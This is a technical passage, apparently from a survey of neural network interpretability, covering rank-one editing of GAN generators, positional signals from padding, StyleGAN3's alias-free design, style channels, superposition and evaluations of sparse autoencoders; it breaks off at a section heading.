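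$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}-2\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns the dome key into (0, 2) and the arch key into (2, 0), as intended. If we had used the dome key itself as the edit direction, the arches would also have become pointed, because the two keys share their first number. The factor C⁻¹ prevents this by changing the direction to one that the arch key does not activate.

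With more keys than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Suppose plain wall has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 0). The best rank-one edit still makes domes fully pointed, but it also changes the arches and the wall. The arches become (1, 1), which is half round and half pointed, and the wall becomes (1, −1).

A real generator layer also includes nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction from this formula and searched for the best Λ numerically. A user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places where the change should apply. For larger changes, the method uses several directions.

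### What the edits changed

In separate edits to a StyleGAN2 church generator, Bau and colleagues replaced domes with spires and with trees. The training photographs don't show trees growing from towers, so the tree edit puts a familiar object where the generator would not normally put it. The researchers generated 10,000 pictures and used a segmentation model to measure how much of the dome area had changed to the target class. They measured unwanted changes outside the domes with LPIPS, a visual difference score where 0 means no difference.

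| Method | Domes to spires: area changed | Unwanted change | Domes to trees: area changed | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The restricted method changed more of the domes and less of everything else. It used one direction for trees and ten for spires, so only the tree edit was strictly rank one. In 73% of comparisons, raters preferred its spire pictures to those made by retraining all the weights. However, they preferred the unedited pictures to the edited ones 64% of the time.

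The restriction can also weaken an edit. In a face generator, 78.4% of pictures showed a smile before the restricted edit and 84.4% after it. Changing one layer without restricting the direction raised the figure to 90.9%, but caused much more unwanted change (0.30 against 0.04).

Another edit removed the imitation watermarks that the church generator had learned from stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, the researchers found 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. A rank-one edit left none in either place. Ablating the 30 units that best matched the watermarks left none in the middle but six at the bottom. Ablating 60 units still left four at the bottom and distorted the rest of the picture.

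The edit closest to a rule about relations between objects changed how windows affect reflections. In a Progressive GAN kitchen generator, inserting windows also brightens the reflections on shiny tables. Bau and colleagues made 15 pairs of scenes with and without windows, marked the reflections, and searched for a rank-one change that would swap bright reflections with dim ones. After the edit, adding windows dimmed the reflections. Bau and colleagues show example pictures but do not report how often the reversal succeeded, and they did not try to edit the rule that keeps doors out of the sky.

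To change an object's shape, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, let a user drag points in about ten generated pictures, for instance to lengthen cats' ears, and trained the generator to reproduce the change. They made more examples by combining each shape with new random colours and textures, since the same distortion still fits when only these change. The edited generators applied the new shapes to pictures outside the training examples. Adding the weight changes from two edits, such as one for the face and one for the eyes, produced both effects.

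Wang and colleagues could not train a generator to produce the asymmetrical cats using examples that changed only the left ear. When they hid the right half of every example during training, the edited generator changed both ears, although it had received no instruction about right ears. They suggest that the original generator is biased towards symmetry. The same weights probably shape both ears, which would make it hard to change one alone.

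### Does a successful edit show where a rule is stored?

If changing one layer turns domes into trees, that doesn't prove the layer contains the rule for domes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenges this kind of inference in language models. Many researchers identify a component that seems to hold a fact, edit it, and treat success as confirmation. But a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger, or that the chosen location is necessary or the best one. The paper also presents evidence that editing can work better at locations other than the ones these methods identify.

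Suppose layer A sets a reflection signal equal to the brightness of the window, and the next layer, B, copies that signal to the table. Changing either layer's weight from 1 to −1 makes brighter windows produce darker reflections. A successful edit of B therefore doesn't show that B connects windows with reflections, since B may only pass on a signal that A has already computed.

This objection applies to the kitchen edit. Bau and colleagues tried each layer separately and chose layer 6 because a rank-one change there came closest to the target. Layer 6 is therefore the best place for this edit by their measure, but that is not independent evidence of where the original rule is. The patch test doesn't provide such evidence either, because it shows which layers suit the method, and many layers passed it.

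The shape edits strengthen the objection. Wang and colleagues compared changes to all the weights, changes to one layer, and changes of rank at most 50 to one layer. The LPIPS scores below measure how much the edited region differs from the desired shape, so lower is better.

| Generator | All weights | One layer | One layer, rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Horses | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
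| Houses | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

All three methods worked, and changing all the weights worked slightly better than the other two. Changing all the weights had done much worse in the dome experiment, but Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, which their extra examples reduce. That poor result is therefore weak evidence that the rule for domes is in a single layer.

Wang and colleagues chose which layer to edit by testing the results on separate examples. Layer 2 worked best for coarse changes of shape and layer 9 for finer ones in all three generators. This is some evidence that different layers offer control at different scales, but it doesn't show that they store the rules for those shapes.

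The method also works in networks that don't generate images. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used a single edited photograph to make a classifier treat snowy roads like ordinary ones. The classifier then made fewer errors on vehicles in snow, and its accuracy on 246 other photographs containing snow fell only from 92.27% to 91.05%. For their large-scale tests, they too chose the layer by its performance on separate images.

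A rank-one edit can respond to only one direction in a layer's input, so an edit that changes domes across 10,000 pictures and little else shows that domes share a direction in that input which most other parts of the pictures lack. The weights that produce this direction may be in earlier layers, and later layers may do much of the processing that turns it into a dome.

### How position enters a convolutional network

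A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so by itself it cannot distinguish the top of a picture from the bottom. Progressive GAN's first layer provides information about position because it has separate weights for each position on its 4×4 grid. StyleGAN starts from a fixed 4×4 block with different values at each position. Both networks also get a less obvious signal about position from the edges of their feature maps.

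At an edge, a 3×3 convolution needs values from beyond the grid, and the network supplies zeros (zero padding). In a row of nine cells that all contain 1, replacing each cell by the sum of itself and its two neighbours gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. Repeating the step gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. The input was the same everywhere, but the output now varies with distance from the edge, and this effect reaches one cell further inwards with each layer. Unequal weights can also make the left edge differ from the right. Applied to the original row, weights of 1 for the left neighbour, 1 for the cell itself and 2 for the right neighbour give 3 at the left edge, 4 in the middle and 2 at the right edge.

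Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, showed that generators use this signal. They started with SinGAN, which learns from a single picture and receives random noise with the same distribution at every position. Without padding, they proved, the average of each feature is the same everywhere, and the relation between two positions depends only on the offset between them. Padding changes the average to

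$$\mathbb{E}(y_i) = \sum_k w_k\,c\;\mathbb{1}(x_k \notin \text{Pad}) + b$$

where y_i is the feature at position i, w_k are the weights, c is the average input after the nonlinearity, and b is a constant. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for a real input and 0 for padding. Near an edge some terms disappear, so the average depends on position.

When Xu and colleagues removed the padding from SinGAN, its pictures still contained patches of balloon texture, but the ground and sky no longer appeared in their usual places. They also replaced StyleGAN2's 4×4 starting block with a block of identical values. The generator still produced structured pictures with similar borders when it had padding, but without it, one colour or pattern covered the whole picture.

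The padding signal is distinctive at corners and edges but may be identical across the centre, so Xu and colleagues also tried giving the generator explicit coordinates. With these and a new training method, a single StyleGAN2 designed for 256×256 pictures could produce images at several sizes, up to 1024×1024.

They report that DCGAN and Progressive GAN also rely on padding much more than they had expected, even though the first layer already provides position. This makes the door experiment harder to interpret. Sky is usually near the top of a picture, so a door might fail there because of the height rather than the sky. Height is probably not the whole explanation, since doors also failed in trees, which often stand beside buildings at the height of a door. A direct test would be to move a wall's features to a higher position in layer 4 and insert the door units there.

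### When detail sticks to the pixel grid

Position also affects finer detail. When a head turns in a video, the hairs should move with it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that in StyleGAN2 the hairs often stay at the same pixel coordinates while the head moves. They showed this by averaging pictures generated from many slightly different latent vectors. If details moved with the head, the average should be evenly blurred, but much of the fur in an animal's picture remained sharp. They concluded that coarse features mainly control whether finer features are present, but not exactly where they are.

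Sources of this fixed position include padding, StyleGAN2's per-pixel noise, and aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for a grid appears as a false, coarser one. Enlarging a feature map by copying each value into a 2×2 block leaves faint traces of the old grid. A convolution can then detect whether a cell is in the left or right half of its block. After several doublings, these distinctions combine into an exact coordinate, like the digits of a binary number. Smoother methods of enlargement leave fainter traces, but Karras and colleagues found that networks can amplify even slight ones. Nonlinear steps also cause aliasing, because they create sharp corners in the signal that the grid can't represent.

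Their remedy, StyleGAN3, treats each feature map as samples of a continuous signal. The goal is that shifting the input of a layer and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output. This property is called equivariance:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{t}(z)) = \mathbf{t}(\mathbf{f}(z))$$

Here f is the layer, t is the shift and z is the continuous signal. To achieve this, Karras and colleagues replaced the fixed starting block with a set of smooth waves, which they could shift by any distance, and removed the noise. They extended the feature maps beyond the picture so that the edges no longer reveal position. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) gives the margin as 10 pixels. They also used much stronger filters when enlarging the maps. Around each nonlinear step, the network doubles the resolution, applies the step, filters out detail that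 is too fine, and returns to the original grid.

The researchers shifted the input and compared the new picture with a shifted copy of the old one. They scored the match in decibels, with higher scores for smaller differences. The table converts the scores for shifts into a typical error per colour value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Generator of faces | FID | Shift score | Typical error | Rotation score |
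|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – | – | – |
| StyleGAN2 with wave input | 4.79 | 16.23 | 0.31 | 10.81 |
| StyleGAN3-T | 4.62 | 63.01 | 0.0014 | 13.12 |
| StyleGAN3-R | 4.50 | 66.65 | 0.0009 | 40.48 |

StyleGAN3-R also handles rotation, because its convolutions use only the values at a single position and its filters are nearly the same in all directions. *Image Generation Models* lists shift scores between 59 and 66 for the two versions of StyleGAN3 across six image collections, so the result isn't limited to one set of faces.

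Fixed pixel coordinates aren't needed for realistic pictures, since FID didn't get worse without them. This is consistent with the finding that SinGAN and StyleGAN2 depend on padding, because StyleGAN3 can get position from its wave input instead. Karras and colleagues report that when the generator was trained without the unwanted cues, its feature maps came to include coordinate systems that attach details to the surfaces of objects, although the training objective doesn't require them.

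## Are objects stored in single units or in directions across many units?

Bau and colleagues added doors to pictures of churches by raising 20 units together. They turned domes into trees using a pattern that ran across all the units in a layer's input. Neither experiment shows whether individual units are natural parts of the generator's representation or only a convenient means of changing it.

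The question has a simple geometric form. Let h be the list of a layer's values at one position, and let d be a list of weights of the same length whose squares add up to 1. The strength of the direction d in h is the weighted sum

$$d \cdot h = \sum_u d_u h_u$$

A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all others. Subtracting (d·h)d from the activations h removes the direction d. When d is a single unit, this sets that unit to zero, which is ordinary ablation.

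Suppose a layer stores trees in a direction with equal weights on 100 units. Ablating one unit weakens the tree signal by 1%, and ablating 20 weakens it by 20%. An experimenter who knew the direction could remove the whole signal in one step without changing anything at right angles to that direction.

### Which axes are special?

The axes of the latent vector z are not special, because rotating z leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. An experiment by Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, might seem to contradict this. They studied a small GAN that makes 28×28-pixel pictures of clothing from 100 latent numbers. They changed one number at a time and recorded how a classifier's scores for "sandal", "coat" and other classes responded. Only a few numbers had a large effect on each class's score. A second method, which adjusted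 all 100 numbers at once, picked mostly the same ones, with an average overlap of 75%.

But some latent numbers would matter more than others even if each class depended on a random direction. In a random direction across 100 numbers, the ten largest weights account for about 44% of the total squared weight, so the result doesn't show that individual latent numbers have their own meanings.

The units inside a Progressive GAN have special axes because the step that shrinks negative values treats each unit separately. The other steps would allow a rotation, since the next convolution's weights could compensate for it and the rescaling at each position depends only on the sum of squares, which a rotation doesn't change. But the shrinking step turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, −0.2). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which this step leaves unchanged, and rotating back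 gives (1, −1) instead.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, calls such axes a privileged basis. StyleGAN's design also favours them, because each style multiplies one feature map by one number. If the layer were rotated, the same operation would have to mix several maps.

A privileged axis can represent an object by itself, but it does not have to. Progressive GAN applies the same nonlinear step in its first layer, yet only two units there were clearly related to any object.

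In image classifiers, single units matched concepts more often than random mixtures of units did. When Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the units with such mixtures in *Network Dissection*, most of the matches disappeared, even though the mixtures were rotations, which lose no information.

This shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but random directions are a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction gives each unit a typical weight of 1/16, so any unit that matches trees contributes little to the mixture. A carefully chosen direction might still match trees better than any single unit does. The test also used classifiers, and a generator's units could behave differently.

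### Three ways to find a direction

Researchers have mostly looked for such directions in StyleGAN's intermediate list w, which the mapping network computes from z. Three well-known methods look for directions that meet different criteria.

InterFaceGAN, published by Shen and colleagues in 2020, starts from labels. A classifier sorts generated pictures into those with an attribute, such as grey hair, and those without it. The method then finds a flat boundary between the two groups of latent vectors and moves across it at a right angle:

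$$n \cdot w + b = 0, \qquad w' = w + \alpha n$$

Here n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, b sets the boundary's position and α is the size of the step. With n = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the vector w = (1, 0) gives n·w + b = −0.4, which puts it on the side without grey hair. A step of α = 1 moves it to (1.6, 0.8), where the result is +0.6, on the side with grey hair. The method needs about 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without it, according to *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020).

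GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, finds directions without using labels. It draws many latent vectors, records the resulting values of w (or, for BigGAN, the values in a layer), and computes their principal components, the directions along which those values vary most. Suppose two numbers each have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 3. The first component is the direction (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 8, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 2. The method would find no direction that stands out in z itself, because a standard Gaussian varies equally in every direction. Someone has to inspect the generated images to find out what each component does.

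Shen and Zhou's SeFa needs neither labels nor pictures, only the generator's weights. StyleGAN computes the styles from w by a linear map, s = Aw + b. Moving w by a unit step n changes the styles by An, so SeFa looks for the n that makes this change largest. The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. For example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{T}A = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

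The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. A unit step along (0.71, 0.71) changes the styles by 3, and a unit step along (0.71, −0.71) changes them by 1.

None of these criteria guarantees that a direction controls only one thing. A boundary for grey hair can also depend on wrinkles if wrinkles raise the classifier's grey-hair score. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so if the directions for two attributes are 60 degrees apart, at most one of them can be a principal component. SeFa's direction of largest change in the styles may alter several objects at once. When Wu and colleagues compared methods on faces, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction added wrinkles and its lipstick direction sometimes changed the person's identity, while GANSpace's lipstick direction lightened the whole face.

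The effect of a direction also depends on which layers receive it. Normally every layer of StyleGAN gets the same w, but an experimenter can give each layer its own. Yang, Shen and Zhou did this with scene generators and, according to Wu and colleagues' summary, found that early layers control the layout, middle layers the presence of objects, and late layers the final rendering. Most of the object units previously found through dissection in Progressive GAN were also in the middle layers, so two quite different methods gave the same result for where objects become prominent.

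### One number for each feature map

Wu and colleagues asked whether style channels might be better controls than directions in w. StyleGAN2 has one style channel for each feature map that enters a convolution. The convolution multiplies the weights applied to that map by the style's value, which has the same effect as scaling the map. Changing a single style channel is therefore the closest equivalent in StyleGAN2 to changing a single unit.

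A generator that makes 1024×1024-pixel pictures has 9,088 style channels. Of these, 6,048 scale the feature maps, and the other 3,040 belong to small blocks that convert the maps at each resolution into red, green and blue. The same network has 512 numbers in w, or 9,216 if each of its 18 layers receives its own w.

To compare these sets of numbers, the researchers used a face generator and 40 classifiers for attributes such as smiling or lipstick. They generated 500,000 pictures and kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. For each attribute, they took the 2% of pictures with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest, then trained a model on half of these pictures to predict the attribute from the latent numbers.

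They derived three scores from these models. Disentanglement is high if each number helps predict at most one attribute. Completeness is high if a single number is enough to predict each attribute. If two numbers help predict smiling and nothing else, they are perfectly disentangled, but the representation of smiling is incomplete. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

| Numbers compared | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
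|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary pictures* | | | |
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| *Pictures with a different w in each layer* | | | |
| A separate w for each layer | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Style channels | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The two halves of the table come from different pictures, so only scores within the same half are comparable. Style channels and w predict the attributes almost equally well, but the style channels spread each attribute over fewer numbers. In the lower half of the table, the competing representation has 9,216 numbers and still scores lower than the style channels. This is evidence against the explanation that style channels do better than w because there are more of them (9,088 numbers against 512), which gives more chances of a close match.

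Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the network each number affects. Changing one number in w alters the styles of a whole layer or of all the layers, whereas a style channel acts on one feature map.

The scores measure prediction, however, not control. A channel for wrinkles might predict grey hair simply because the two often occur together.

### Channels that act on one region

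A style has the same value at every position, but its effect can still be local. If a feature map is strong on hair and near zero elsewhere, scaling it mainly changes the hair. To find such channels, Wu and colleagues computed how sensitive each part of the picture was to a small change in each channel, on a 32×32 grid. A segmentation model marked regions such as hair, mouth and clothes on the same grid. For channel u and region c, they then calculated an overlap coefficient:

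$$OC_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}$$

G_u is the sensitivity map and M_c is the region's mask. The threshold t_u,c selects the most sensitive cells, as many as the region contains. The square in the denominator favours small regions, where a good overlap is harder to get by chance. If 60 of the 100 selected cells lie in a 100-cell region, the coefficient is 0.006. If 12 of the 20 selected cells lie in a 20-cell region, the coefficient is 0.03, although the proportion is the same.

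The researchers repeated this for 1,000 pictures. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region had the highest coefficient in most of the pictures and no other region came first more than half as often. Unlike dissection, which compares where a unit is active with where an object appears, this test measures where changes to a channel take effect, so it already provides some causal evidence, though only for very small changes.

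| Generator | Channels that scale feature maps | Locally active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1024×1024 | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars, 512×384 | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms, 128×128 | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

Clothes accounted for 34.9% of the local channels in the face generator and hair for 21%. In the bedroom generator, the most common region was the bed, with 27.6%. Nearly all the local channels were in the middle layers. None of the channels in the colour-conversion blocks was local, and changing them altered colours but not shapes.

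The bedroom figure is the most relevant to objects in scenes, and it is by far the lowest. It could be lower even if bedrooms are just as orderly inside the generator. Faces in the training set have similar positions and parts, while furniture varies in position and may be absent, so it is harder for one region to rank first in most bedroom pictures. The generators also differ in resolution, and the segmentation models have different lists of classes.

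A localised channel isn't necessarily meaningful, so the researchers also changed the most localised channels in the face generator and judged the results themselves.

| Region | Meaningful among ranks 1–5 | Among ranks 6–10 | Among ranks 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hair | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Nose | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Mouth | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Clothes | 5 | 1 | 3 |
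| Eyes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Neck | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ears | 3 | 1 | 2 |

For each region, between 4 and 10 of the top 10 channels controlled something the researchers found meaningful (the sum of the first two columns). Some of these controls were very specific. For example, separate ear channels changed whether the ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

The proportion falls quickly further down the ranking. Across all nine regions, 82% of the top 5 channels were meaningful, compared with 46% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Most of the 1,871 local channels rank lower still, so we can't tell from the table what share of them has a clear meaning. The judgements were subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and several channels may control much the same thing, such as the size of the lips.

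### When one channel is enough

Wu and colleagues also started with an attribute and looked for matching channels. They took 1,000 pictures that clearly showed the attribute and measured how far each style channel differed from its average over all generated pictures, in standard deviations. They ranked the channels by the size of the mean difference divided by its spread. A channel with a mean difference of 2 scores 4 if the spread is 0.5, but only 1 if the spread is 2, because many of the pictures then lack the difference.

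A correlated channel can also score highly, so the researchers changed the 30 highest-scoring channels for each attribute by hand. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those 16, the highest-scoring channel did. They found only one controlling channel each for black hair and grey hair, but several for bangs, each producing a different style. For the other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", they found no single channel that controlled the attribute without side effects.

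A word such as "young" covers changes to skin, hair and face shape. A generator could represent each change in its own unit and still have no unit for youth. Whether an attribute is stored in one unit or many therefore depends partly on the words we use to describe the picture.

Changing single channels also had fewer side effects than moving along directions in w. The researchers compared the methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick. They used each method to change the target attribute by the same amount, as measured by a classifier, and then measured how much the scores for all other attributes changed. Those scores changed less with style channels than with GANSpace or InterFaceGAN, over the whole range of changes tested. The comparison covers only three attributes, which were chosen because every method had found a direction for them.

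These edits can take the generator outside its normal states. The linear map from w to the styles has only 512 inputs, so its 9,088 outputs always lie on a surface of at most 512 dimensions. Changing one style while holding the others fixed usually moves the styles off that surface. Wu and colleagues found signs of a related problem with real photographs. Searching directly for the styles that best reproduced a photograph gave a closer match than searching for w, but later edits looked the least natural. They reduced the problem by first estimating the styles with a network and then searching for only 50 steps.

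For many face attributes, then, a single axis in StyleGAN2 works better than the directions that GANSpace and InterFaceGAN found. We can't assume the same of trees or tables in Progressive GAN. That model has no style channels, and ablating its 20 best tree units left almost half of the tree area.

### More features than units

Units may fail to match single objects because a layer has to represent more things than it has units. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its value affects the network's behaviour for both. The best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network uses overlapping directions to store more features than a layer has dimensions.

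A layer of two units can illustrate this with three features. Give the features the directions

$$d_{\text{door}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{tree}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{lamp}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

which are 120 degrees apart. The first unit has the value −0.5 for a tree and also for a lamp, so it cannot distinguish them. Yet the directions can. If only a door is present, the layer holds (1, 0), and the three weighted sums are 1 for the door, −0.5 for the tree and −0.5 for the lamp. Ignoring negative results leaves just the door.

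This works only if few features occur together. With a door and a tree, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two positive sums correspond to the right features, but at half strength. With all three features present, the directions add up to (0, 0), so the layer records none of them.

In a larger layer with 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, compared with −0.5 for the directions above. Thousands of features could share such a layer with little interference if only a few were active at each position.

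A feature can be spread over many units without superposition. A network with two units and two features has room to give each feature its own unit, but it could instead store the features along the diagonals, so that both units respond to both features. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were at least as many units as features. They also stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, where most of the research has been done.

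The GAN experiments don't show whether objects are stored in single units or in directions across many units. The living-room generator had 65 units for sofas in one layer, which looks more like duplication than a shortage of units. But weakening units that contributed to defects also damaged defect-free parts of pictures, as we would expect if different features shared those units. The same damage could equally occur if the units represented something simple, such as a texture, that appears in both defects and well-formed objects.

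### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does use overlapping directions, neither dissection nor principal components can recover them all. Dissection examines one unit at a time, and a layer of 512 units has at most 512 principal components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for a larger set. It rewrites each list of values h as a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h:

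$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the W's are matrices of trained weights, and the b's are trained constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. With 32 features per unit, a common ratio, a layer of 512 units would have a dictionary of 16,384 directions. In a convolutional generator, one could treat the 512 values at each position as a separate example of h.

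Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1\right]$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ, so explaining h with a few strong features usually gives a lower total than explaining it with many. In the example with three directions, the rows of W_enc could be the directions themselves. A door on its own would then give f = (1, 0, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly.

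Barez and colleagues note that the autoencoder could lower the penalty in this objective without changing the result, by halving every feature strength and doubling every column of W_dec. Designers therefore usually fix the length of each column at 1.

The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. If the correct strength is 1, the loss for a computed strength f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

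Another problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. In an autoencoder for living rooms, a "leather sofa" feature might replace the "sofa" feature whenever the sofa is leather. The "sofa" feature would then miss leather sofas, even though the layer represented all sofas.

### Are the features better than the units?

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to an image generator, SDXL Turbo, but the most direct recent comparisons of sparse autoencoders with single units and random dictionaries used networks that analyse images or text.

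In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 100 random units of the vision model DINOv3 with 100 random features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For each unit or feature, a diffusion model generated four pictures, with guidance towards pictures that activated it strongly. The language model GPT-5.4 then looked for a concept that the four pictures shared and rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

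| | Mean rating | Share rated above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 2.24 | 28% |
| Transcoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

A gap of 46 percentage points between two samples of 100 is far too large to be due to chance. But this was a pilot with an automated judge, and ratings of this kind vary from one judge to another. In a related test, four people rated pictures of features made by the same method, but not the single units. Their individual average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57.

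The pictures also show only what activates a feature strongly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a feature for which the most strongly activating pictures contain a tennis ball. Pictures that activate it less strongly show green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no visible ball. A judge who saw only the strongest examples would call it a ball feature. Raters had called a ceiling unit in the living-room generator a sofa unit for the same reason.

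Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a dictionary has to capture the network's own features to get good ratings. They started with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each example from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder with dictionaries of exactly the right size.

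An autoencoder can evidently rebuild its input fairly well from the wrong directions. When every direction was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features for each example, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is probably more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

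For real networks, where nobody knows the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines in which part of the autoencoder stayed random. They tested these on language models, mainly one with two billion parameters. In one baseline, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. A milder baseline let each direction move but kept its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or above.

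| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Quality of text descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact and not others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows use different types of autoencoder and different settings, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The third row supports this conclusion most clearly. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with a concept such as positive sentiment by chance.

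The directions in the mild baseline can still learn a great deal, so their good scores don't show that learning is unnecessary. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to some real feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully fixed baselines are a cleaner test, and they do clearly worse at explaining variance and at changing single facts. Only about 30% of the features with a fixed encoder had a description score above 0.7.

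The pilot on DINOv3 had no such baseline. Its transcoder features were easier to interpret than units, but features from a random dictionary trained on the same layer might have been easier to interpret than units too.

The choice of measure also matters. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision models and three sets of photographs. All 27 combinations rebuilt the models' values well, explaining between 89% and 99% of the variance, but they did less well on interpretability. To measure this, the researchers had a language model read captions of picture patches, guess what a feature represented, and use the guess to predict the feature's strength in other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual strength ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations.

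This score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures, including one designed to test whether a feature responds to a single concept. In a small survey covering only two features, the language model's scores for 14 pictures correlated with people's scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). A low score may also reflect poor captions. The study didn't include single units, so it can't show whether single units or directions are easier to interpret, but it shows that the answer could depend on the measure.

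A generator allows a more decisive test, because researchers can see what a direction adds to or removes from a picture. In layer 4 of the church generator, they could compare removing a sparse autoencoder's best tree feature with ablating the 20 tree units. They would need to make the two changes equally large inside the layer, and to apply the same selection process to features from a random dictionary. If removing the learned feature erased more trees and damaged the buildings less, that would be good evidence that the generator stores trees in a direction and not in separate units.

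## Does a generator represent more of a scene than the picture shows?

When Bau and colleagues ablated the tree units in their church generator, about half of the tree area disappeared. Walls and windows appeared in its place, as if the trees had been cut down in front of a finished building. They inferred that the generator had computed more details than the original picture needed, which they think strongly suggests that it has learned a structured statistical model of the scene rather than just a summary of visible pixel patterns.

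Their example pictures fit another explanation equally well. The intact generator may encode nothing about the wall behind a tree, and the later layers may produce a wall only once the tree signal is gone, by continuing the building on either side. Photo-editing software can fill the gap left by a deleted tree in the same way, and its plausible result doesn't show that the wall was stored anywhere. Nobody can check the revealed wall for accuracy either, because there is no real building behind a tree in a generated picture.

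### How to test for a hidden wall

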